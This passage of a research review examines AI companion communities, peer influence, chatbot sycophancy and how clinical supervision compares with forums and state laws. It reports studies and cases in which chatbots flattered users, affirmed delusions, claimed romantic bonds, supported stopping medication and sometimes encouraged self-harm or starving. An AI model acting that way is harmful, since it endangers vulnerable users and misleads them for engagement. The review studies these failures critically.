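Hostility could plausibly strengthen peer influence in this way, but no one has measured the effect. Researchers would need to compare what the same people write before and after they move to private groups, and those groups have good reason to refuse access. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI already object to outsiders who contact members without permission.

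### Encouragement of harm and persona chatbots

Direct encouragement of harm is harder to find in studies of ordinary companion forums. Huang and colleagues quote someone who, while browsing chatbots, was disturbed to find people role-playing sexual violence and abuse and everyone in the comments acting as if it were normal. This is one person's impression of what others wrote, and people who enjoy a violent story do not necessarily approve of violence. But norms can form in a similar way, because a newcomer who sees no objections may conclude that nobody has any.

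The strongest evidence comes from people who make persona chatbots for each other. *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025 by the network analysis company Graphika, examined five platforms where users create or share such chatbots: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Graphika's analysts also collected the 20,000 most popular posts over six months from each of eight Reddit forums, and read public Discord servers and archives of the anonymous message board 4chan. For eating disorders and self-harm, they started from a map they already had of accounts on X whose owners shared an interest in these subjects.

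Graphika found that these eating disorder and self-harm networks, which existed long before persona chatbots, were quick to adopt them. Some personas act as companions in the illness, claiming to do the same things as the user and praising the user for continuing. Others berate users to make them stricter with themselves. Members shared both kinds on X, Tumblr and other sites, and explained to each other how to make them. Insulting people about their weight was divisive even within these networks, but some makers advertised their chatbots as doing it.

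Graphika suggests that the personas meet a social need, because people in these networks often say they joined to feel less alone. If so, a persona could replace some of what members used to get from each other. Someone who wanted company in restricting food once had to find another member who was awake and willing, and that member might recover, leave or have second thoughts.

Members of chatbot-making groups also reward each other. Some skilled makers take requests, ask others to test their work, or let people vote on which character to create next. One 4chan community has held weekly competitions since 2021. Graphika's examples come mainly from people who make erotic chatbots, not from the eating disorder networks. But votes and requests could reward makers the way laughter rewards boys in deviancy training. Unlike a boy's story about shoplifting, a persona can keep talking to strangers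 after its maker has lost interest or recovered.

Many chatbot makers probably see themselves as publishing, not influencing anyone. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) notes that some use chatbots in place of social media posts because the site gives them no better way to address their audience. Most of the characters in that study appeared to be relatively harmless fan fiction. Some claimed to be therapists or invited users to talk about serious subjects such as self-harm, which could help or hurt depending on what the chatbot said next. The study covered only how people create characters, not how others use them.

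Graphika found that when a few members of the Reddit forums were troubled because a character seemed to be conscious, others generally corrected them. *Philosophical vertigo* describes the reverse in spiral communities, so the response to such a belief evidently depends a great deal on where someone expresses it. People who build characters know that someone wrote the personality, which may make them harder to convince that a character is conscious.

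Members also agreed that under-18s should stay off platforms with sexually explicit chatbots. Concern for children may not have been their only motive. Graphika links the discussion to reports that Character.AI had tightened its moderation after a teenage user killed himself, and describes minors as a "liability" in members' eyes, so adults who wanted fewer restrictions had another reason to want teenagers gone. Members agreed less about fictional minors. Graphika counted more than 10,000 chatbots that presented sexualised minors, nearly all on one platform. Some Reddit members thought such characters went too far, while people on the 4chan board showed little concern.

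Graphika sells monitoring services to companies and governments, so it benefits if they take online threats seriously. This is a reason to be cautious about its emphasis, but not to doubt that the chatbots existed, since the analysts named several and showed messages the chatbots wrote.

They measured how available the personas were. One berating persona had been used in more than 15,000 chats, but this is a count of conversations, not people. Some users may have been ill and others merely curious, and Graphika's analysts opened chats to test the personas. Nobody followed the users to see whether they ate less or harmed themselves more. Selection is also a serious problem, as it is with forum members who read posts to be triggered. People who look for a chatbot that will berate them for eating have very likely been restricting food already, though the chatbot could still make them worse.

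Findings about eating disorder and self-harm networks should not be applied to people with AI partners. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who posts a picture of an imaginary wedding has joined a very different group from someone who shares an anorexia-coach chatbot, although both use chatbots and talk to other users.

### Changes over time

Lee and colleagues tracked the tone of posts and comments on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI before and after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many members found that their companions had changed. The tone had been growing slightly more positive, but after the release it grew steadily more negative, and members sounded less in control. They shared fewer pictures and creative prompts and wrote more about updates.

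Thousands of people had lost something at the same moment, as when staff cancel leave for a whole ward, so the change in tone alone does not show that distress spread from member to member. Members may also have upset each other further by discussing the loss (co-rumination), or consoled each other and kept the tone from falling more. Researchers cannot separate these effects using only a forum's average tone.

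Other researchers have followed individual users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who had companions with several control groups. The companion users posted about a third more often than one control group but not significantly more than another. They were also about 18% less interactive than one of the control groups, which the researchers thought might indicate introspection. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how users' language changes after a company alters or withdraws a companion.

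These designs are better than a single snapshot, but they test the effects of companions and of companies' decisions. To test the effect of other members, researchers could compare newcomers who got different replies, since the replies depend partly on who happens to be online. Some people who write about quitting a job or dropping a friend will get mostly approval, and others with similar stories will get mostly caution. If the first group later withdrew further than the second, this would be fairly good evidence of influence, as long as the researchers could show that the two groups' original posts were alike.

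### What posts leave out

Most people on these forums probably never write anything. *Illusions of Intimacy* reports that the Character.AI forum had 2.5 million members but only about 1.1 million posts and comments, and many people will have written more than one. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, newcomers who introduce themselves often mention that they had been reading for a long time. They might have taken up other members' habits or beliefs before they wrote anything that researchers could study.

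Observational studies include almost no data from private servers. If people with the most unusual beliefs, or those most afraid of ridicule, are the most likely to move to these servers, public posts will make companion communities look calmer than they are. Public posts could also make the communities look worse than they are, since people who are content may see no reason to discuss their companion in public.

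Posts are also poor evidence of what people do offline. Someone who announces that they have given up on human relationships may have lunch with a friend the next day, and someone who writes cheerfully about their companion may be missing work and eating little. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred harms and benefits from what people chose to write, and that people with extreme experiences may be more likely to post.

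Posts also do not reveal who has a personality disorder unless people mention it. Eight of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees volunteered that they had autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and about half described past trauma. None of these is a personality disorder, and 13 volunteers, 11 of them women, are not a representative sample of 75,000 members.

One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote about having borderline personality disorder. They found talking to people exhausting because their brain was always searching for a threat or an insult. In therapy they had learned to counter these thoughts, but doing so took constant effort. With their AI companion the searching stopped, and they had more energy left for their human friends. They credited both the chatbot and the therapy, and did not mention whether other members had made any difference.

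## What the chatbot itself contributes

Members of a companion community spend much of their time talking in private to a chatbot that answers every message at any hour. In a therapy group, other patients get tired, change the subject or go home, and when one patient approves of something harmful, the others can hear it and object. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its user could therefore reward harmful talk more often than a therapy group would.

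### Where sycophancy comes from

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Companies then adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new replies. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that score well. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those replies higher, and the chatbot learns to agree more often.

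Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, each reply's probability changes according to its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and before this training the chatbot agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections, agreement rises to 54% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14% when β is 1. A chatbot that initially agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 3% with β at 1 and agreement scoring one point higher. Training therefore does little damage on questions where the model already corrects the mistake almost every time, as it can with the name of a capital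 city. It can hardly be that reliable on whether a user is right to drop a friend.

Shapira and his colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the right one. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. For the others, training on these scores should make a chatbot less sycophantic, so human feedback does not always lead to flattery.

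They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. They did not test this. If they are right, training on companion users' ratings of their own chats would be especially risky.

Personas are another source of sycophancy. When a user writes a character, the model imitates that character. A character described as an adoring partner will approve of most things, even if the underlying model does not usually flatter people. Some personas Graphika found in eating disorder networks praised users for staying ill.

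### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test in the 2025 preprint of the same work used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. This suggests that a forum could sometimes correct what a chatbot encourages, although members of a companion forum may be gentler with each other.

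In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. After eight rounds, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person. Yet participants rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that gives users what they like has little reason to make its chatbot disagree.

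Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and deliberately asked about fairly minor conflicts. They did not study people with BPD, but a chatbot that makes someone less likely to apologize could do a lot of damage if that person's relationships are already unstable.

A sycophantic chatbot could also raise the rewards for harmful talk without favouring it over other talk, because people may take different things to a chatbot than to a group. Suppose a well-run group gives a member 10 approvals for harmful talk and 30 for other talk. The matching principle then predicts that 25% of the member's talk will be harmful. Now suppose the member also turns to a chatbot, mostly for the talk that the group discourages, and gets 30 approvals there for harmful talk and 10 for other talk. The member now has 40 approvals for each kind of talk, so the predicted share of harmful talk rises to 50%. As before,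 the predicted increase is more believable than the exact figure.

### Records of real conversations

*Illusions of Intimacy* analysed more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that people posted on companion forums in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots' emotional tone followed the users'. After a user suddenly expressed strong sadness or anger, the chatbot's next reply contained more of that emotion than usual. This is a little like co-rumination, although overall the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than the users.

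The chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of users' most sexual or violent messages. They played along less often with messages about self-harm. About 12% of replies to those messages were polite refusals, and about 27% were incoherent or gave no real answer. When a user said they planned to attempt suicide that night, one chatbot replied "Goodbye". The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the replies and agreed with human raters only 61% of the time.

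The researchers also examined other members' replies to posts showing harmful chatbot output. The largest theme was humour and entertainment, which covered more than a quarter of the topics they identified. As in deviancy training, the laughter might encourage members to look for worse output to post. But people may laugh at a chatbot's absurdity without approving of what it wrote. The analysis also combined self-harm with sex, violence and harassment. People tend to post their strangest conversations, so the screenshots are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

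Complete chat histories avoid that problem, but so far researchers have obtained them mainly from people who were harmed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users whose logs showed signs of delusions. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

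Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%, or roughly seven cases, which would be serious misconduct for a therapist even once.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached would probably both express romantic interest and talk for longer.

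The researchers chose people who had come to harm, so the logs show what can happen when things go wrong but not how often they do. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They joined this community after the harm, and it may have been part of their recovery.

### Tests of particular products

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) tested Character.AI with advice from psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab. The testers posed as teenagers and adults and tried to draw out harmful replies, including ones about sex, violence and self-harm. The product refused many of the sexual prompts from teenage accounts, but testers still got sexual role-play and dangerous advice. They also had some good conversations, such as ones about friendship and dealing with peer pressure. The results show that determined testers could get harmful replies in early 2025,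 but are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would have seen.

In January 2026, two American consumer groups published a less adversarial test, *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026). One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants. The researcher had one conversation of about 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular therapist or psychiatrist characters on Character.AI.

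At first the characters warned against stopping medication suddenly, but two of them later supported the user in stopping and provided a plan. One of these two had asked early on whether the user had talked to a doctor. Sixteen messages later it praised the user's "bravery" for deciding to stop, and eventually it advised ignoring the doctor. The researcher playing the user kept returning to the subject, as a frustrated patient might. Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens.

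The two groups campaign for tighter regulation, but companies have acknowledged the same weakness. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Someone at Anthropic who works on the problem explained that, as a conversation grows, earlier messages have more influence on what the model writes next. This matters for AI companions because people talk to them for months.

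*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do better. The researchers took 589 extracts from the conversations of 18 harmed users, gave each model the extract up to a particular user message, and had another model judge its reply. The table shows how often each kind of behaviour appeared in three sets of replies.

| Behaviour | Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
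|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62% | 36% | About 21% |
| Supporting or expressing delusions | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Claiming a bond with the user, or similar | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Assisting self-harm or violence | 12% | 7% | Under 1% |

The middle column matters because the researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Even the same model would usually do better on a second try, so comparing GPT-5.4 with the original replies would exaggerate the improvement. GPT-5.4 still did much better than GPT-4o on the same test. It discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations.

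Progress in other companies' models was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a bond with the user, or did something similar, in 27% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One version of Grok 4.20 assisted harm in 12% of replies. Long conversations also remained a problem. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and this rose to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the extracts.

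*DelusionEval* tested general models without the personas that companion users write for them. A safer model may behave worse when it plays a character. It may also behave better in real use than in the test, since a conversation it handled from the start might not have gone so wrong.

### Controlled studies of companion use

A few experiments have tested whether chatbots make people less lonely. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-year students at the start of their course. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

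Other experiments were more favourable. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion relieved loneliness temporarily, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The same paper notes that in what appears to be the UBC experiment, the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person. That meeting may have helped as much as the texting. Both sets of results could also be right if a chat makes someone feel better that evening but leaves them with no more friends two weeks later.

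Giving up AI for a while may slightly reduce loneliness and increase social contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The 14-day group became a little less lonely, met more people and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and during the break some asked other people for help instead. Someone who uses an AI companion because they have nobody else to ask might find such a break much harder.

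The evidence on dependence is weaker. Hengesbach and Winters cite a controlled study in which people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. But these were correlations with usage, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users that shares its title with the Elon University survey, has the same problem. Heavier use in general went with higher well-being, but people who used the chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively. They also tended to have fewer friends offline.

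The best evidence on distress is the comparison of Reddit users in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship*, several kinds of distressed language became more common among people who used companions, although users also described in interviews feeling validated and practising social skills. People may have taken up a companion because their lives were getting worse, and a comparison of posts cannot fully rule this out.

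None of these studies was about personality disorders, or about what companion users do to one another.

### Lawsuits and individual cases

Most of the best-known claims against companion companies remain unproven in court. Hengesbach and Winters describe lawsuits over the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old who had talked at length to Character.AI chatbots. The families alleged that the children became isolated and that the chatbots did not intervene when the children mentioned suicide. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five lawsuits, including these two. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on whether the chatbot contributed to the death. OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT, including one from the family of a 16-year-old.

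Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in October released previously secret parts of the complaint. The state alleges that in 2025 some of the chatbots encouraged users to starve or harm themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight. In another exchange, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm to go further.

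The circumstances of these conversations are unclear. The complaint says some users were children but does not give the ages of the people in its examples. Oberoi quotes no reply from the company to the allegations, so Character.AI's position has to be inferred from its actions. It has restricted open-ended chats for under-18s and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not, which is consistent with those changes having worked, but one reporter's attempt is a very small test.

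Some cases involve secrecy rather than encouragement. In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Chatterjee (2026) reports on a woman who died at 29, having confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A chatbot could reply kindly to every such message and still leave everyone who might have helped unaware.

Such cases cannot give a rate of harm, because they come to light when somebody dies or is badly hurt, while uneventful conversations stay private. Character.AI reports more than 20 million users a month, and in a population that large some people will die by suicide whether or not a chatbot affects them. To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or follow what happens when a company changes its product. The cases are reasons to worry about companions, but most concern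 one person alone with a chatbot, so they are not evidence that members of companion communities harm each other.

### Relief and correction

*Illusions of Intimacy* cites a survey of Replika users in which 3% credited the chatbot with easing their suicidal thoughts. That share is small, but the benefit to those people is very important if they are right about the cause. Surveys of users tend to miss people who stopped using the product because it did not help.

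Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial, cited by Moore, Anthis and colleagues, in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. The chatbot's makers had trained it on good clinical practice. Most companions lack that training, so the trial shows that a chatbot can help but is not evidence that Replika or a user's persona does.

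A well-designed chatbot might even counteract what peers encourage. In the original matching example, where harmful talk got 30 approvals and other talk got 10, a chatbot that added 20 approvals for other talk alone would cut the predicted harmful share from 75% to 50%. It could do this even when no therapist or moderator is awake. Nobody has tested this in a companion community. But in the experiment on real conflicts, people who talked to the less flattering chatbot were more willing to make peace than those who talked to the sycophantic one, though they were also less keen to come back.

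### How far a chatbot resembles a peer

A companion can reward people much as a friend does, with attention, sympathy and declarations of love. It can also dwell on a problem for as long as the user wants. In Giletta's study of Italian adolescents, depressive symptoms spread only between very best friends, and some users feel that close to a companion. Unlike a friend, a chatbot has no troubles of its own, so the user is spared the burden of supporting it but also never has to stop discussing their own problems to do so.

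A chatbot can send a sympathetic reply within seconds of a user reporting self-harm, whereas DBT therapists sometimes impose a 24-hour wait after an episode. A quick reply could relieve someone who experiences that wait as rejection, but it could also reward the self-harm when a reward has the most effect.

Most other kinds of peer influence do not apply when the peer is a chatbot. It cannot injure itself, skip a meal or recover, so it has no behaviour of its own to imitate. A single chatbot also cannot set a group norm through its habits or compete to be the most unwell member. But a persona can claim to have had such experiences. One of the therapist characters in the consumer groups' test told its user, "I've lived pieces of this too". Users who know this is fiction may still respond to it, as people do to characters in novels, and a persona that claims to share their illness could give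 them something to imitate or compete with.

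## What a clinician does in a group and who does it in a companion community

A clinician who supervises a therapy group chooses the members, sets a structure, limits talk of self-harm, interrupts harmful conversations, rewards other behaviour, watches for risk, acts in a crisis and follows up afterwards. Treatment manuals describe these tasks in detail, but there is little evidence about most of them individually because trials usually test a whole treatment. A companion community has no clinician, but moderators, chatbots, companies and the law do some of this work.

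### How therapists supervise a group

Therapists first decide who can join. A German pilot study, *Dialectical Behavioral Therapy for Adolescents (DBT-A)*, enrolled girls and young women aged 13 to 19 who had injured themselves or shown suicidal behaviour in the past 16 weeks and met at least three criteria for BPD. It excluded anyone who had a psychotic disorder or whose main diagnosis was substance abuse or an eating disorder. Everyone in such a group has recently self-harmed or been suicidal, so selecting members this way does little to keep people who self-harm apart.

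Clinicians differ on whether new members should join a group that has already started. Counseling Today recommends closed membership because it helps members trust each other. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* describes an American trial for adults with BPD in which patients can join about every five weeks. Linehan (2025), the psychologist who developed DBT, lists this as a decision for each programme, along with whether members should have similar problems. The two experiments that mixed antisocial teenagers with others had opposite results, so they don't settle the second question.

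A full timetable leaves group members little time to tell stories about self-harm. The trial protocol *Dialectical behavior therapy for justice-involved veterans* allots five minutes to a mindfulness exercise, 20 to reviewing homework and 30 to learning a new skill, after which members get more homework. Providing structure is better supported by evidence than most of the clinician's other jobs, since violence was rarer during structured activities in after-school programmes, though that evidence comes from 12-year-olds at school rather than patients.

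DBT also has rules about what members tell each other. Ebright Collaborative's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy (DBT) Skills Group Orientation Guide* reproduces these rules, which forbid members to discuss problem behaviour that "could be contagious to others", in sessions or outside them, or to start a private relationship that they could not discuss in the group. Under MHS's *Program Rules Expectations* (2026), the rules of a DBT clinic, giving specific details of self-injury counts as disrespectful, like interrupting someone. A member who does it gets a warning and may then have to take a break or leave.

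These rules rest mostly on clinical custom. The small effect in the experiment with imagined friends gives them some indirect support. But members of the Manchester groups discussed self-harm together, and the largest trial detected no increase in it. Nobody seems to have compared otherwise identical groups with and without such a rule.

DBT patients can follow the rule more easily because they have somewhere else to talk about self-harm. Rathus and Miller (2015), in *DBT Skills Manual for Adolescents*, write that severely affected teenagers at risk of suicidal behaviour need, at a minimum, a practitioner other than the group's trainers to assess and manage that risk. Patients record their urges and actions on a diary card, and the individual therapist goes through each episode with them to find where a skill might have helped. Individual sessions deal with life-threatening behaviour first,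 while the group focuses on teaching skills.

The individual therapist also makes it easier for a group leader to stop a harmful conversation without leaving the person to cope alone. According to a training handout from Psychotherapy Academy, the leader can tell a member to phone their own therapist for coaching, even during a session. DBT groups typically have two trainers, so one can keep teaching while the other helps someone who is struggling.

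When trainers review homework, members get attention for trying a new skill rather than for getting worse. This may matter because Linehan reports that in her team's research, greater use of DBT skills statistically accounted for reductions in suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-injury. However, patients who were already recovering may have found the skills easier to use, and the finding does not show whether the group's attention encouraged anyone to use them.

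The Carlat Report's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy* notes that "no-harm contracts", a common way of preparing for a crisis, have no proven benefit in reducing suicide. In *Application of an Exploratory DBT–Based Psychotherapy Program for Suicide‐Related Symptoms*, a Chinese study, therapists made a "non-suicide agreement" with patients, recorded emergency contacts and asked patients to get in touch before acting on an urge. The agreement that DBT patients usually sign covers the goals and rules of the treatment instead.

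Part of following up is noticing who is missing. DBT members have to call ahead if they will miss a session, and they lose their place only after missing four in a row, so a leader has several weeks to find out what is wrong. In the American trial for adults with BPD, a licensed psychologist supervises the leaders, who also meet with a consultation team every week. The team might notice if a leader was encouraging the wrong behaviour.

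### Who does these jobs in a companion community

| Job | Evidence that it helps in groups | Who does it in a companion community |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Conflicting | Mostly nobody, though some private groups require an invitation and companies set age limits for chatbots |
| Setting a structure | Some, from after-school programmes | Moderators set rules and topics, but no timetable |
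| Limiting talk of self-harm | Indirect | Moderators on the forum, and the chatbot in private if it refuses |
| Interrupting and redirecting | Little | Moderators and other members, often after many people have read the post |
| Rewarding other behaviour | Some, from research on DBT skills | Members, through replies and votes, and the chatbot, though both can also reward harmful talk |
| Watching for risk | Mostly custom | Moderators when someone reports a post, and companies' software in private chats |
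| Acting in a crisis | Mostly custom | The chatbot, by suggesting a crisis line, and any member who happens to be online |
| Following up | Mostly custom | Usually nobody |

Moderators have far more people to look after than therapists do. A DBT group might have two trainers for eight members. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, even 25 moderators would mean one for about every 3,000 members. The forum's rule that members should report problems instead of confronting each other may prevent a lot of unkindness, but it leaves a few volunteers to do most of the interrupting.

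The biggest gap in a companion community is that nobody does the individual therapist's job. A DBT group leader who stops a story about self-harm can send the person to their individual therapist. If a moderator deletes the same story, its writer may go back to a chatbot, which might suggest a crisis line or agree with them for hours. DBT's ban on private relationships would also make little sense in a community whose members come to talk about their relationships with AI companions.

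Companies do some of the clinician's work inside their own products. Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats in 2025 and said this year that it would also direct users who mention self-harm or suicide to support, monitor conversations more closely and let users block each other (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Blocking helps someone who is being harassed, but two people who encourage each other to self-harm are unlikely to use it.

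### Laws on companion chatbots

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, counts 16 state chatbot laws signed this year alone, apparently because it uses a broader definition. Congress had not passed a law on chatbots as of August.

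All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting when a user mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to help. The laws therefore mostly cover watching for risk and acting in a crisis.

None of these protocols appears to cover what users say to each other. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals with what a chatbot produces and how it responds to a user. The protocol in New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) applies to self-harm "expressed by a user to the AI companion", and the one in Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001* (2026) applies to "user prompts". These laws require a company to respond when a member tells its chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, but they require nothing of the people who run a forum where a member posts the same thing.

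Forums may have duties under other laws. California, for example, already required social media platforms to let people report cyberbullying of minors, but members who congratulate each other on giving up their friends are not cyberbullying anyone.

California's law covers persona chatbots because the company that runs the platform is responsible for every companion chatbot on it, no matter who wrote the character. The law would apply to a persona that encouraged self-harm but not to a forum post that recommended the persona. The protocol it requires is limited to suicide and self-harm. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the 12 laws have protocols that also cover other harms, such as eating disorders, which would cover more of the personas Graphika found.

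The laws do less to ensure follow-up. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The count will show how often the notice appeared, but not whether anyone called or felt better. Oregon's law comes closer to what a therapist would do. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, the chatbot must take further action, which the company must determine using "clinical best practices and expertise". Colorado and Georgia also require companies to escalate repeated or severe cases.

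The law provides little structure. California requires chatbots to remind users known to be under 18, at least every three hours, to take a break. A whole DBT skills session is shorter than that interval.

Recent laws focus on children, and their extra protections will not cover adults with BPD. From 1 January 2027, New York will ban a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the rules. Encouraging self-harm is among the banned features, and companies will have to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). In September, California passed a law that requires companies to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

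How well any of this works will depend on enforcement. JCOTS warns that the state laws have many exemptions and vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", and that attorneys general often have too few staff. California also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement there does not depend entirely on the state.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid. Its legal costs were enormous, but according to its court filings, as reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI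 Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits over users' deaths therefore contributed to the bankruptcy but were not the only cause.

In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated only the day before, as its initial bidder, at $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors.

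The sale worried the states because of what users had told the chatbots. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that an earlier draft contract had left out all nine conditions the states had set.

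These risk scores show a drawback of having a company watch for risk. A therapist's note that a patient may be suicidal is part of the patient's care, whereas Character.AI's scores became part of what it offered for sale. Users who hear about this may be less willing to tell any chatbot that they are in danger, which would make the legally required protocols less useful.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and planned to keep the platform running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adult users are to keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety standards. The court has yet to approve the sale. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects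 to complete the sale around the end of the month.

A new owner has to obey the law but can abandon voluntary safeguards, such as users' ability to block each other. The attorneys general similarly argue in their filing that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards that state law requires. Character.AI introduced its limits on teenagers' chats before most of the state laws existed, and a new owner could undo any parts of those limits that no law covers.

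If Character.AI shut down, millions of people could lose their characters at once. The release of GPT-5 upset many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI even though they could still use ChatGPT. A therapist who closes a practice can refer patients to another clinician and explain who is at risk. After a platform shutdown, volunteer moderators on other companies' sites would probably do much of the work of consoling people.

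### Whether communities are worse without a clinician

Nobody has compared similar companion communities with and without a clinician, so the evidence is indirect. Supervisors can do harm, as when after-school leaders encouraged deviant talk or DBT therapists left patients ashamed. A community without a clinician avoids these particular harms. However, these cases are evidence against bad supervision and do not show that members would do better with none.

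Moderators may also be good at the job. Counseling Today wrote in 2014 that moderators of self-injury sites typically had little or no mental health training. But a moderator who has lost an AI companion may console a grieving member better than a therapist who finds the attachment absurd. Many members of self-harm forums had gone there after feeling badly treated by professionals, and some might leave if a clinician took charge. These are good reasons to expect that some moderators help, but researchers have not tested this on companion forums.

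Members can leave, unlike the men at Penetanguishene, who could not drop out of their programme. This freedom probably protects some members, but it gives less protection to those who enjoy the approval that is harming them. Members who leave the forum may also keep using the chatbot. Teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI often went back within weeks.

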